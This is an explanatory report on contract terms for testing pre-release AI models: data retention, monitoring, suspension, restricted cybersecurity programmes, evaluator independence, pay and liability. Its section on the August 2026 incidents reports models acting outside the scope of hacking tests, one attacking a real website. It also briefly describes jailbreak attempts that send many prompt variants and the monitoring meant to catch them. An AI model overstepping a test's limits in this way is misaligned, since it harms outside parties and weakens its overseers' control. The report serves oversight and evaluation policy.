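The customer must obtain any consents and give any notices that this use requires. For example, a retailer that tests an assistant on real complaints must make sure that Google may use the complainants' names and messages. Google must treat the test data as confidential, so it can learn from the complaints but can't publish them.

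Customers who have accepted Google's data processing addendum keep it during the test, but in a weaker form:

- Google switches off the addendum's provision for deletion during the term. It deletes test data only when the customer's main Google Cloud agreement expires. A company that tests a product for six weeks and remains a customer for eight years could have its test data in Google's systems for all eight.
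- Google's commitments on data location don't apply. A German company that normally keeps its data in the EU can't assume that its test data will stay there.
- The customer doesn't get "access transparency", Google's records of when its staff view customer data.
- Test products don't count as "Audited Services".
- Google emails the customer before a new outside subcontractor starts handling test data, but a customer who objects can only leave the test or the programme.

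For customers without the addendum, Google's general privacy policy covers any personal data in the test, and Google can amend that policy.

Google keeps its right to use the data after a customer leaves the programme, because the clause granting that right survives termination by notice from either side. It is less clear whether the right survives the product's release. From then on, only the main agreement governs the product, and the survival clause seems to cover only termination by notice. A customer could argue that it regains the normal deletion rights over its old test data on release. Google could reply that data collected during the test remains subject to the test's terms.

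### The Gemini opt-in

Google Cloud's terms of March 2024 for testing Gemini features are narrower. They cover prompts and outputs in a particular "project", the unit in which a Google Cloud customer groups its resources, so a company can limit what it shares by testing in a separate project. Google may use this data for three purposes:

1. making results relevant and of high quality;
2. diagnosing problems and checking the model's performance;
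3. improving the preview services and any other Google Cloud Platform services, using only aggregated, de-identified or pseudonymised data.

Google doesn't have to remove names for the first two, so an engineer investigating a bad answer could presumably read the prompt as the customer wrote it.

The safeguards on the third purpose vary in strength. Aggregated data consists of summary figures, such as the share of prompts about databases. De-identified data is what remains after Google removes details naming a person or customer. Pseudonymised data has codes in place of names, and EU law still treats it as personal data because anyone with the key can reverse the codes.

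De-identification also does little to protect trade secrets. If a programmer pastes in code containing an unpublished pricing formula, removing the company's name leaves the formula intact. Google owns any improvements it makes using the de-identified data.

A customer can opt out of providing more data, after which Google will "initiate deletion" of the data it already has. The terms set no deadline for finishing the deletion, and Google may keep and use de-identified data perpetually.

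The opt-out form for Google's *Trusted Tester Program* on Google Cloud requires customers who also want deletion to request it separately by emailing their Google contact. The form cites numbered clauses that the Gemini terms don't have, so Google probably wrote it for other versions of the terms. A Gemini tester would be safer sending both requests.

### Opting out after a month

Suppose two companies test a Google coding assistant from 2 April to 2 May 2024. One tests under the Gemini opt-in. The other tests under the programme agreement, has accepted the data processing addendum, and has a main agreement that expires on 31 December 2027.

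| Date | Gemini opt-in | Programme agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April 2024 | The company opts in for one project | The company joins the test |
| 15 April | A programmer pastes in the pricing formula, and Google may read it to diagnose a fault | A programmer pastes in the pricing formula, and Google may use it to improve the assistant |
| 22 April | Google makes a de-identified copy | Google still has the original |
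| 2 May | The company opts out, and Google starts deleting the original | The company leaves, but Google may keep and use the original |
| 31 December 2027 | Google may still have the de-identified copy | Google must delete the original under the addendum |

The first company's original prompts are deleted years earlier, but Google's right to keep the formula ends on a set date only for the second company.

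If Google hadn't made a de-identified copy of the first company's prompt by 2 May, the company could argue that Google should delete the prompt without making one, though the terms don't expressly forbid making a copy. The terms also don't require Google to undo improvements it has already made. If Google had trained a model on the de-identified copy, deleting the copy wouldn't undo that training.

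### Retention rules for the most capable models

Some business customers have a zero data retention arrangement, under which the developer doesn't store prompts and outputs after processing them. Anthropic restricted this arrangement in June 2026, when it released Claude Mythos 5 to approved partners and Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has more safeguards.

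Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models for which the company keeps prompts and outputs for at least 30 days by default. The latest, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, were added on 9 November. Under Anthropic's service terms, this rule overrides any earlier promise of zero retention.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. A system can't detect this pattern if it deletes each request immediately.

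By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags something, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Anthropic may keep flagged material for up to two years, even for customers with zero retention.

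The rule also applies when customers reach these models through other companies' clouds, though there it concerns storage and doesn't show what those companies do with data from their own previews:

- According to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon Bedrock blocks a request if the customer has chosen zero retention and the model requires storage.
- On Microsoft's Foundry, a customer with zero retention needs a separate Azure subscription to use the models.
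- On Anthropic's own platform, a customer can turn on storage for one workspace and leave the others unchanged. A team that wants to try Fable should therefore create a new workspace and not change the one that handles its confidential work.

Anthropic has since offered alternatives to the rule. Eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention for internal business applications. Under a newer arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, eligible customers can keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

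OpenAI took a different position in August 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) noted. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI said it would continue to offer zero retention and was testing a system called Private Safety Processing. The customer stores the content, and automated systems look for patterns across requests. OpenAI's staff receive only the type and severity of a suspected problem, except that OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review.

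The two companies' policies are closer than this suggests. Under its API documentation, OpenAI may make models ineligible for zero retention for specific customers if it gives them written notice in advance. Under one form of retention, OpenAI stores encrypted content that its staff can't review unless the law requires it. Under another, OpenAI may keep flagged content and have people read it where reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Customers without a special arrangement can expect OpenAI to keep logs for up to 30 days.

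Zero retention also does not cover many uploaded files. Files that customers upload to OpenAI's file-storage service stay there until someone deletes them or they reach an expiry date set by the customer, and Anthropic's equivalent works the same way. Anthropic also keeps data from large batches of requests for 29 days. A customer with zero retention who wants Claude to read a PDF can avoid creating a lasting copy by including the PDF in the request itself instead of putting it in file storage.

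### The problem for outside evaluators

An outside evaluator has a reason to avoid storage by the developer even if its prompts contain no personal data. The developer could train its next model on stored test questions, and that model might then score well because it had seen the answers. Employees who read the transcripts could also learn what the evaluator looks for and fix those particular failures without making the model safer in general.

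In its 2025 account of external testing, OpenAI said that it gave evaluators "zero-data retention where needed". It didn't say who decides when it is needed or which evaluators received it.

None of the supplier clauses OpenAI has released limits what it may do with the evaluator's prompts. The researcher excerpt might protect the evaluator's test questions if the full contract binds both sides. An evaluator would be safer with a clause that forbids OpenAI from storing, studying or training on the evaluator's test data without the evaluator's permission.

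A zero-retention clause would need to cover the tools as well as the model. On OpenAI's public API, zero retention doesn't cover the fine-tuning and evaluation services, which store data until the user deletes it. An evaluator who wants to fine-tune a model to bring out its dangerous abilities would therefore need a special arrangement to avoid leaving a copy of the training examples with the developer.

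Developers have legitimate reasons to want records. An evaluator may be using a model without its usual safeguards, and anyone who stole the evaluator's password could use it too. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests audit trails that record who connected and what they did. A developer could log the account, time and number of requests without keeping the prompts. The developer would then find it harder to check a disputed result, but the evaluator could keep the transcripts and share the relevant ones.

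Evaluators usually can't verify that a developer has deleted their data, so they may also want to hold some questions back. For example, an evaluator with 300 questions of similar difficulty could use 200 before launch and save 100. If the developer's next model scored 85% on the 200 old questions and 65% on the 100 new ones, the evaluator would have good reason to suspect that the old questions had leaked. A small gap would be reassuring but wouldn't prove that the developer had deleted anything.

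The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires developers that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues note that the Code doesn't specify what this means in practice, and propose three levels based on access to the model, information about it and time to test it. A developer could provide plenty of all three and still store every prompt, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that "appropriate" access bars the developer from storing or analysing the evaluator's inputs and outputs. To prevent that, the evaluator would need a specific rule in the Code or a clause in its own contract, and only the contract would help with a developer that hasn't signed the Code.

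### What to keep out of a preview

The plainest advice is in Google's Gemini opt-in, which states in capital letters that customers should not use the preview services to process sensitive confidential information, personal data or data subject to legal or regulatory requirements. Following this advice would rule out most companies' real customer records, contracts and payroll files.

Other terms limit the use of specific kinds of data. Under Google's programme agreement, healthcare organisations covered by the US privacy law HIPAA may not enter protected health information without Google's written consent, and nobody may use test products for materials covered by US arms-export rules. OpenAI requires customers to sign a healthcare addendum before entering protected health information and warns that some services aren't suitable for it even then. Anthropic's healthcare agreement generally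 doesn't cover beta features unless Anthropic lists them as eligible.

A tester should also leave out of prompts and uploads anything that belongs to someone else. A customer that opts in to the Gemini programme represents that it has all the rights and consents Google needs to use the data. A law firm that pasted in a client's draft contract could breach both its duty to the client and its promise to Google.

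Invented data avoids most of these problems. The company with the delivery spreadsheet could make up 500 deliveries with the same columns and the same kinds of mistakes, including missing dates and duplicate orders. It should create these from scratch, because changing only the names in the real file would still show the developer its actual routes, prices and delays.

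## Monitoring, suspension and withdrawal of access

A company can keep its secrets out of a preview by testing with invented data, but the developer may still be able to see which features the company tries, how often, and where it gets stuck. The developer may also be able to stop the test before the company has finished. The company should check whether the agreement lets the developer monitor use, when the developer may suspend access, and whether it has to give notice or reasons.

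### The right to watch and the ability to watch

Most testers use a model that runs on the developer's servers, so the developer is technically able to record who connected, when, and what they asked, even if the contract never mentions monitoring. An express monitoring clause gives the developer permission to do this and may limit what it can look for.

Without such a clause, a tester who objects has to rely on other terms. Anthropic's commercial terms, for example, make prompts and outputs the customer's confidential information, which Anthropic may use only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations. If an employee read a customer's prompts out of curiosity, Anthropic would presumably be in breach.

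Neither Google Workspace's tester agreement nor Google Cloud's programme agreement has an express monitoring clause. But the Google Cloud agreement lets Google use test data to "analyze" its products, which probably covers studying how a customer uses them.

The sections on betas in OpenAI's and Anthropic's service terms don't mention monitoring either. Beta testers still shouldn't expect privacy, because both companies have general usage policies that provide for monitoring. OpenAI says it monitors and enforces its policies, with privacy safeguards. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* quotes a similar statement about "detection and monitoring", and Anthropic's commercial terms make that policy part of the contract.

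Customers must also cooperate with Anthropic's reasonable requests for information about their identity and use of the services. A bank that sent hundreds of prompts about breaking into payment systems might have to explain that it was testing its own defences.

A developer with the right to monitor use may not be able to do so, especially when another company hosts the model. Under Anthropic's service terms, running Claude on Amazon's or Google's cloud doesn't by itself give Anthropic access to a customer's prompts and outputs. Anthropic's retention rule for its most capable models expressly allows it to review the stored data for safety, but on those clouds it needs the host's help to do so. Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags, so Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* is open only to Bedrock customers who have an exemption from data retention.

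### Grounds, notice and reasons

| Terms | Grounds for suspension | Notice or reasons | Ending the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Workspace tester agreement | None needed | None required | Either side, immediately |
| Google Cloud programme agreement | None needed | The basis, "if reasonably practicable" | Either side, immediately |
| OpenAI section on betas | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
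| Anthropic commercial terms | A list of grounds | Reasonable efforts to give written notice | Customer at any time; Anthropic usually with 30 days' notice |

The Workspace agreement doesn't require Google to explain why it has stopped a tester's access to a product. A Google Cloud customer should normally learn the reason, but the Cloud agreement sets no deadline for the explanation and provides no appeal. Google may also change a test product without notice, so a customer could keep its access but lose the feature it was testing.

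Suspension alone doesn't end the Workspace agreement, so it doesn't trigger the tester's duty to return or destroy records. A suspended tester can keep their notes until one side gives written notice, although the notes remain confidential.

OpenAI's beta terms don't guarantee that a beta will run without interruption or ever reach general release. Under its usage policies, people who break or circumvent its rules may lose access. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement let customers leave if an update materially reduced what the services could do, unless the update was to a beta feature.

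Anthropic's commercial terms are the most specific. It may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that:

- there is a risk to its services or an attack on them;
- the customer or its users are breaking the law, Anthropic's policies or certain restrictions on use;
- the law prohibits Anthropic from serving the customer, or doing so would materially increase its costs.

Anthropic may also suspend access if a supplier cuts off something it needs to provide the service. A customer could therefore lose access without having done anything wrong. But because the grounds are limited, the customer can argue that none of them applies, which a tester under Google's terms can't do. If the problem can be solved, Anthropic must make reasonable efforts to restore access afterward.

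These protections may not help much if Anthropic discontinues a beta. It offers betas "on a temporary basis", and the 30-day notice requirement applies to ending the whole agreement. Anthropic could probably withdraw one beta feature from everyone without ending anyone's agreement.

Testers of Microsoft previews would need to check their own agreements for suspension clauses.

### Restricted models for cybersecurity

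Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted access to models that are good at hacking in 2026, but they have published different amounts about their conditions.

Project Glasswing began with about 50 partners using Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access. No monitoring or revocation clause for Glasswing is public, although the partners' agreements may contain one.

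Anthropic has published much more about its Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes some safeguards for approved security professionals. The programme covers newer Mythos models as well as models that anyone can use, so it isn't only an early-access programme. Glasswing partners may have agreed to different terms.

Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email that one recipient made public in September, makes the relaxed safeguards subject to "ongoing monitoring". They apply only to the uses described in the application, and Anthropic reserves the right to revoke or narrow them if it determines that the recipient has gone beyond those uses. Anthropic could revoke them by restoring the normal safeguards, without closing the recipient's account.

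Anthropic replaced the programme's single level of access with three tiers in October. The current conditions include:

- data retention to help Anthropic monitor misuse, unless the organisation has an exemption;
- identity checks, which for an individual may include a passport and a live selfie;
- no use on behalf of customers without separate approval;
- a limit of 75 users for the tier that covers offensive testing, and 25 for the tier that covers the most sensitive infrastructure.

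Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. The programme page contains no promise of notice or an appeal. Users can dispute a particular block through a form, but they may need a different remedy if they have lost access altogether.

Access can also stop because of an administrative mistake. On Anthropic's developer platform, administrators count towards the user limit, so a company with 72 testers and three administrators has filled its 75 places. If it adds one more tester, all of its workspaces lose access under the programme until it removes someone.

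OpenAI calls its scheme Trusted Access for Cyber, and more recently Daybreak. It started a limited preview of one model on 7 May 2026, announced in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). IT Brief New Zealand reported that the model's users would face stricter verification and monitoring requirements, but OpenAI's current overview of Daybreak has no clause on monitoring, notice or revocation.

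The overview limits customers to using Daybreak for internal security work, in the organisation, workspace and project that OpenAI approved. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee access. OpenAI also tells customers who use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention to check that they have set up Private Safety Processing, so zero retention evidently doesn't exempt them from automated monitoring.

OpenAI gives dates for some losses of access. Individual Daybreak users had until 1 October 2026 to meet new account-security requirements, including a physical security key. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, so a researcher who wants to compare it with a later model knows when to finish. The general terms for betas do not guarantee such a date.

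### The August 2026 incidents

A developer that monitors its own servers may still miss a problem in a test run by someone else. On 4 August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of hacking tests run by two outside partners, the UK AI Security Institute and Irregular. Both partners had tested models with reduced safeguards to measure the models' capabilities.

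The institute had deliberately given the models internet access but hadn't explicitly told them how they could use it. It identified 19 events in which models acted outside the scope of the test, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another developer's models. Irregular had meant to keep its test offline, but a configuration mistake left it connected to the internet, and a model attacked a real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise.

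The institute's security monitoring detected unusual activity on 28 July, three days after the test began. The institute contained the activity within about an hour but didn't tell OpenAI until 3 August. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July. OpenAI didn't mention any alert from its own systems in its statement. Even a developer that can read everything a model writes may not know which computers the evaluator has permission to attack, so it needs that information from the evaluator to recognise a breach.

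In the statement, OpenAI promised to review how it identifies risky tests, agrees their scope and decides whether to allow internet access or weaker safeguards. It also promised to review its expectations for isolation, handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring, conditions for stopping a test, and incident reporting. The statement set no new duties for partners, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the outcome of the review, so it isn't clear whether partners now have to do anything differently.

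A contract could turn these topics into specific obligations. For example, it could require an evaluator to list the systems a model may contact, stop the test if the model contacts any other, and tell the developer within 24 hours. Under that deadline, the institute would have had to tell OpenAI by 29 July.

If the developer did more monitoring, however, it would have another way to learn what the evaluator looks for. The evaluator could avoid much of this by monitoring network connections itself and sending the developer only alerts and the relevant logs. The developer would have to trust the evaluator's monitoring, but the institute's quick response suggests this can work, at least once someone notices a problem.

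### Suspension and critical research

A developer with the power to stop dangerous tests can also stop tests that would embarrass it. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that developers should limit their power over outside researchers. Their proposal concerned models already available to the public, not early access.

Longpre and colleagues wrote that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, justification or an opportunity to appeal. A suspension can interrupt all of a researcher's work with that company's models, not only the study that caused it. Longpre and colleagues also described researchers choosing milder topics or sharing results only with close contacts because they didn't know how a company would react.

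They proposed two voluntary commitments:

- A legal safe harbour: the company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws.
- A technical safe harbour: the company promises not to suspend those researchers' accounts or otherwise obstruct their work.

Researchers need both a promise that the company won't sue them and protection against losing access to the model, since neither provides the other. According to the paper, official researcher-access programmes don't solve the problem, because companies choose whom to admit and may favour people they know or agree with.

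Attackers can claim to be researchers. To address this, Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or nonprofits could vouch for researchers in advance, or that companies could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. In their summary of the proposal, they added that researchers would be protected only if they obeyed the law and the disclosure rules, and that someone could check this afterwards.

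Judging good faith after the fact works better for lawsuits than for suspensions, because a court can take months to decide but a developer that sees what looks like an attack has to act immediately. This argument is stronger now that models can do serious hacking. Letting developers suspend access quickly, but requiring them to give reasons and undergo a prompt independent review, would probably be safer than banning them from suspending researchers, and would still make it harder for them to punish criticism.

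Some developers adopted parts of the proposal early. By March 2024, OpenAI had responded to a draft by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Cohere allowed stress testing and adversarial attacks on its API if researchers reported flaws appropriately, but made no explicit legal promise. Meta and Anthropic still reserved sole discretion to decide whether security researchers were acting in good faith.

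The 2026 cybersecurity programmes are narrower. Anthropic lets independent researchers apply for the lowest tier of its programme and aims to answer within two days, so they may not need a contact at the company. But approval relaxes only Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards, so it would not help someone testing whether Claude gives dangerous biological advice. In their published programme conditions, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises to keep open the account of a researcher who follows the rules, and Anthropic can still withdraw access at its sole discretion.

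Mistaken suspensions also affect ordinary customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reported that a company with more than 60 accounts lost access in April 2026. The company complained that it had received no explanation and could appeal only through an online form. Anthropic later restored the accounts, and the only apparent explanation was a false positive, probably from an automated system. The case involved a released product, but a company testing an unreleased one could face the same kind of error days before a launch.

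Early-access testers would gain even more from a safe harbour than the researchers it was designed for. If a researcher loses an account for a public model, a colleague may be able to repeat the test, but nobody outside the programme can do so for an unreleased model. Other testers can also lose access, as happened in 2024 when OpenAI closed early access to Sora after some artists leaked it.

Suppose an evaluator plans to ask an unreleased model 300 questions and sends the developer worrying preliminary results after 200. The developer suspends access the next day. It might be punishing the evaluator, fixing the fault or replacing the model with a newer version. Under terms like Google Workspace's, the developer wouldn't have to give its reason, and confidentiality terms could prevent the evaluator from telling anyone that the test had ended early.

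An evaluator could ask for a contract that limits suspension to security threats, misuse, legal orders and scheduled changes to the model. It could also ask for written reasons for any suspension and permission to publish how much of its test it had completed, such as 200 of 300 questions. A developer could still stop an unsafe test, but it would be harder to use a suspension against a critic without anyone knowing.

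### Withdrawal by government order

A developer can also lose the right to provide access. In June 2026, a US export-control order barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models abruptly for every customer to comply. Its other models remained available.

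The letter didn't give details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, but said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic complied but disputed that this justified a recall.

Anthropic's commercial terms allow it to suspend service immediately when it reasonably believes the law prohibits that service. A promise to explain a suspension has limited use if the government hasn't explained its order to the developer. Customers had also done nothing they could correct to regain access.

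The interruption lasted about three weeks (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). That would be long enough to ruin an evaluation scheduled for the two weeks before a launch, even if the evaluator's contract strictly limited the developer's own power to suspend access.

Glasswing partners initially didn't know whether the order covered them. The order didn't name Mythos Preview, the model they were using, and Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reported that at least some of them had kept their access. Anthropic didn't clarify further.

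## Pay, credits and liability

Many testers get nothing except use of the product. Google Workspace tells individual testers that it "will not provide any compensation for your participation". Business customers in the pre-release programme acknowledge to Google Cloud that neither they nor their users have "any expectation of receiving compensation". These customers also don't get service credits, Google's usual refunds for outages, if a test product fails.

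Google Cloud customers also acknowledge that taking part is voluntary and doesn't make them Google's employees. This would help Google if a tester claimed wages, but US courts look mainly at how people work, whatever the contract calls them. Someone who tries a feature when she feels like it would have a weak claim, but daily tasks and deadlines would strengthen it.

Other testers may get credits (a prepaid amount of model use), a grant, publicity or direct payment. Their value depends on the rest of the agreement. For example, free use of a video generator is worth less to a filmmaker if she needs permission to show the films she makes with it.

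### The Sora protest of November 2024

OpenAI gave a group of artists free access to Sora, its video generator, months before releasing it. On 26 November 2024, some of them put up a page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, where anyone could make videos using the artists' access. According to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024), a developer who examined the page's code found that it connected to OpenAI's servers with fixed login details. The artists hadn't leaked the model itself, so OpenAI could end the public use by cutting off access, which it did after about three hours.

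In their open letter, *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*, Elwes, Akten and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had invited them to be early testers, creative partners and "red teamers", people who look for a system's weaknesses by attacking it. They had come to believe that OpenAI wanted them for "art washing", to persuade the public that Sora was useful to artists. They complained that hundreds of artists were doing "unpaid R&D" for a company valued at $150 billion, and that only a few would win a competition to have their films screened. They also wrote that OpenAI had to approve every output before an artist could share it.

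OpenAI rejected the accusations. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, quotes a spokesperson who said participation was voluntary, "with no obligation to provide feedback or use the tool". The spokesperson added that OpenAI had been glad to offer free access and would keep supporting the artists through grants, events and other programmes. The closure, which OpenAI described as a temporary pause, applied to every artist in the programme, including those who had no part in the leak.

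Press reports gave several figures for the number of people involved:

- About 300 artists had been offered access, according to the letter. OpenAI confirmed only "hundreds".
- The letter names 17 artists and groups and mentions other, anonymous testers. Tech.co put the protesting group at around 20, which would be about 7% of 300.
- More than 630 people had signed the letter by the next morning, according to Quartz. Anyone could sign, so this doesn't show how many testers agreed.

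The musician André Allen Anjos, a tester who didn't join the protest, said that most of the artists were excited to be involved. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends access to Sora video generation tool after artists protest* reports that he thought the protesters didn't represent most participants. He may be right, but his NDA limited what he could say, and artists who disliked the programme may have kept quiet because of their own NDAs.

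The reports also disagree on smaller points. TheWrap's *OpenAI's Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers* dates the closure to Wednesday morning, but Goldman's article, dated Tuesday afternoon, already mentions it. TheWrap also says the artists accused OpenAI of forcing them to share only positive feedback. In the letter, Elwes and colleagues complained about approval of outputs, meaning the videos, but didn't claim that OpenAI dictated their opinions.

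| Claim in the letter | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Artists helped to develop Sora | OpenAI agreed that they had shaped it and helped to set priorities for features and safeguards |
| OpenAI didn't pay them for this | OpenAI mentioned free access and grants, but no pay for testing |
| OpenAI had to approve every output | No contract is public, and OpenAI's statements didn't mention such a rule |
| The programme was more about publicity than art | This is the artists' opinion of OpenAI's motives |

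The claim about approval is the hardest to check. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said artists only had to use Sora responsibly and keep confidential details secret during development. This statement and the letter could both be true, though they seem to conflict. If the NDA treated videos from an unreleased model as confidential, an artist would have needed permission to post one. OpenAI's contract excerpts for evaluators treat outputs this way. Artnet asked the protesters whether OpenAI had the legal standing to stop them from sharing their outputs, and they declined to answer.

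No public source shows whether OpenAI changed the artists' terms after the protest. About two weeks later, it released Sora to the public and temporarily stopped accepting new accounts because demand was so high, according to ABC News' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people*. The public release let artists use Sora without joining a tester programme. OpenAI closed the Sora app on 26 April 2026 and set 24 September as the end date for the API, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

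### Payment for outside evaluators

In November 2025, OpenAI said that it offers all of its third-party assessors compensation, as direct payment, API credits or other help with the cost of using its models. Some assessors decline it. OpenAI said that it pays because outside testing needs stable funding, and that no payment ever depends on the results. It hasn't published the amounts or named the organisations that accept.

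METR takes no money from developers, including for its evaluations, but it accepts access and free tokens from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It uses these for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Most of its income comes from donations, and a small part comes from its contract with the European AI Office. Its supporters include foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute.

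METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public models in March 2026 and in three weeks used about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice partly because it wasn't being billed, and at the time it couldn't set a spending limit on the key. The figure reflects the thieves' use, but it suggests how much METR might have to pay if it bought large amounts of model use itself.

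### How payment and free access affect independence

An evaluator that earned a bonus for a favourable report would have a reason to write one. OpenAI's rule prevents this, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends the same rule for evaluators who work inside a developer. The paper also recommends that these evaluators avoid significant commercial ties to the developer and keep full editorial control. An evaluator doesn't have that control if OpenAI must approve its report.

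A fixed fee can still influence an evaluator that wants to be hired again. Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year, $800,000 of it from one developer. The developer pays the full fee even for a damning report, but it can choose someone else for the next model, and the evaluator would then lose 40% of its income.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could try another agency if the first didn't give them the top rating, so the agencies had a reason to be lenient. Investors relied on top ratings for securities backed by risky mortgages.

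An evaluator can avoid this problem by refusing payment and relying on donations, but it still needs the developer for access to an unreleased model. METR's founder, posting on a forum as elizabethbarnes, wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave free model access as an example. METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships influenced the Frontier Risk Report, even though no company had paid it.

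Using free tokens for general research makes METR more dependent on the developers that provide them. A developer that withdrew its tokens could disrupt research unrelated to its models, as well as tests of the models themselves. METR could reduce this risk by paying for the tokens it uses in its own research.

Donations have drawbacks too. Donors who give because they fear AI might give less to an evaluator that keeps finding little danger, while donations from developers' employees could discourage it from reporting danger. METR's founder wrote that it would accept donations from these employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses all donations from employees of frontier AI companies. METR also competes with those companies for staff, and its founder wrote that fundraising limited its hiring. An evaluator without METR's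 donors might have to choose between accepting a developer's money and doing much less testing.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a law requiring AI companies to pay into a common fund. A separate administrator would choose the evaluator and pay it for completing agreed stages of the work. Companies could object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest but couldn't pick a friendlier one. Evaluators wouldn't earn more for a favourable result. They also wouldn't earn more for finding more failures, because that would give them a reason to exaggerate. Similarly, drug companies in the United States have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992 but don't choose the reviewer.

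Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes a voluntary fund, which would be easier to start. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring its founding members together and provide the first money. But a company could presumably leave after a bad report, so a compulsory fund would protect evaluators better. Kalkar and some of her co-authors work for AI evaluation organisations, which might benefit from such a fund, but this doesn't weaken the comparison with credit ratings. Neither kind of fund would guarantee access to unreleased models, so evaluators would need a separate right of access.

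Readers of an evaluation often can't find out who paid for it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on how much they disclosed. The reports averaged 0.15 out of 2 for disclosing how evaluators were selected and paid, the lowest of nine categories. Seventeen disclosed nothing about this, including all three METR reports in the sample, although METR now explains its funding on its website. These low scores don't show that the evaluators were biased.

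### Who pays if something goes wrong

Testers under Google's agreements bear most of the financial risk as well as working without pay. The Google Workspace agreement limits Google's liability to the value of the tester's feedback or $100, whichever is less. Suppose faulty test software ruins a tester's laptop, and without the cap Google would owe her $2,000:

| Value of her feedback | Most she can recover | Loss she bears |
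|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because she gave none | $0 | $2,000 |
| $40 | $40 | $1,960 |
| $5,000 | $100 | $1,900 |

Feedback is optional under this agreement, but a tester who gives none apparently can't recover anything. The agreement also contains no method for valuing feedback. This matters only for feedback worth less than $100, because the liability cap stops rising at that value.

Google's terms rule out even this amount for lost data, profits or revenue, so a tester whose only loss was a folder of deleted files might get nothing. The limits don't apply to damage that Google causes intentionally. Courts may also refuse to enforce such limits in some cases, especially for consumers, but few people would sue over the value of a laptop.

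Google Cloud's programme agreement is harsher for most business customers. Those outside the European Economic Area and Switzerland can't recover any damages, even for direct losses, and their only remedy is to leave the programme. Customers inside that area are subject to the liability limit in their main Google Cloud agreement, so a company in Paris might recover a loss that a company in London or Chicago couldn't.

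Both agreements also make the tester indemnify Google, which means covering its losses when someone else brings a claim. Suppose a Workspace tester asks an unreleased assistant to email a supplier's customers about a late delivery, and the assistant falsely accuses the supplier of fraud. The supplier sues Google, which spends $30,000 on lawyers and a settlement. Read literally, the agreement makes the tester repay all of it, because the claim is "related to" her use of a Google product. If the same mistake cost her $30,000 in lost profits, Google would owe her nothing, because it excludes liability for them.

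The indemnity has no cap and no exception for faults in Google's product. A California court might not read such general wording as making a tester pay for Google's own negligence, but the tester could still have to argue the point. The Google Cloud version covers legal fees and "any allegation" arising from the customer's use, to the extent the law permits. Google Cloud also excludes test products from the indemnity it usually gives customers.

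It is reasonable to limit Google's liability for a free, unfinished product, since few companies would offer such a product if a single bug could cost them millions. It is also fair for a tester to pay if she deliberately uses the product to defame someone. But Google knows more than she does about the product's faults and can better afford to insure against them. An indemnity that covered only the tester's own misuse would protect Google without making her responsible for the company's mistakes.

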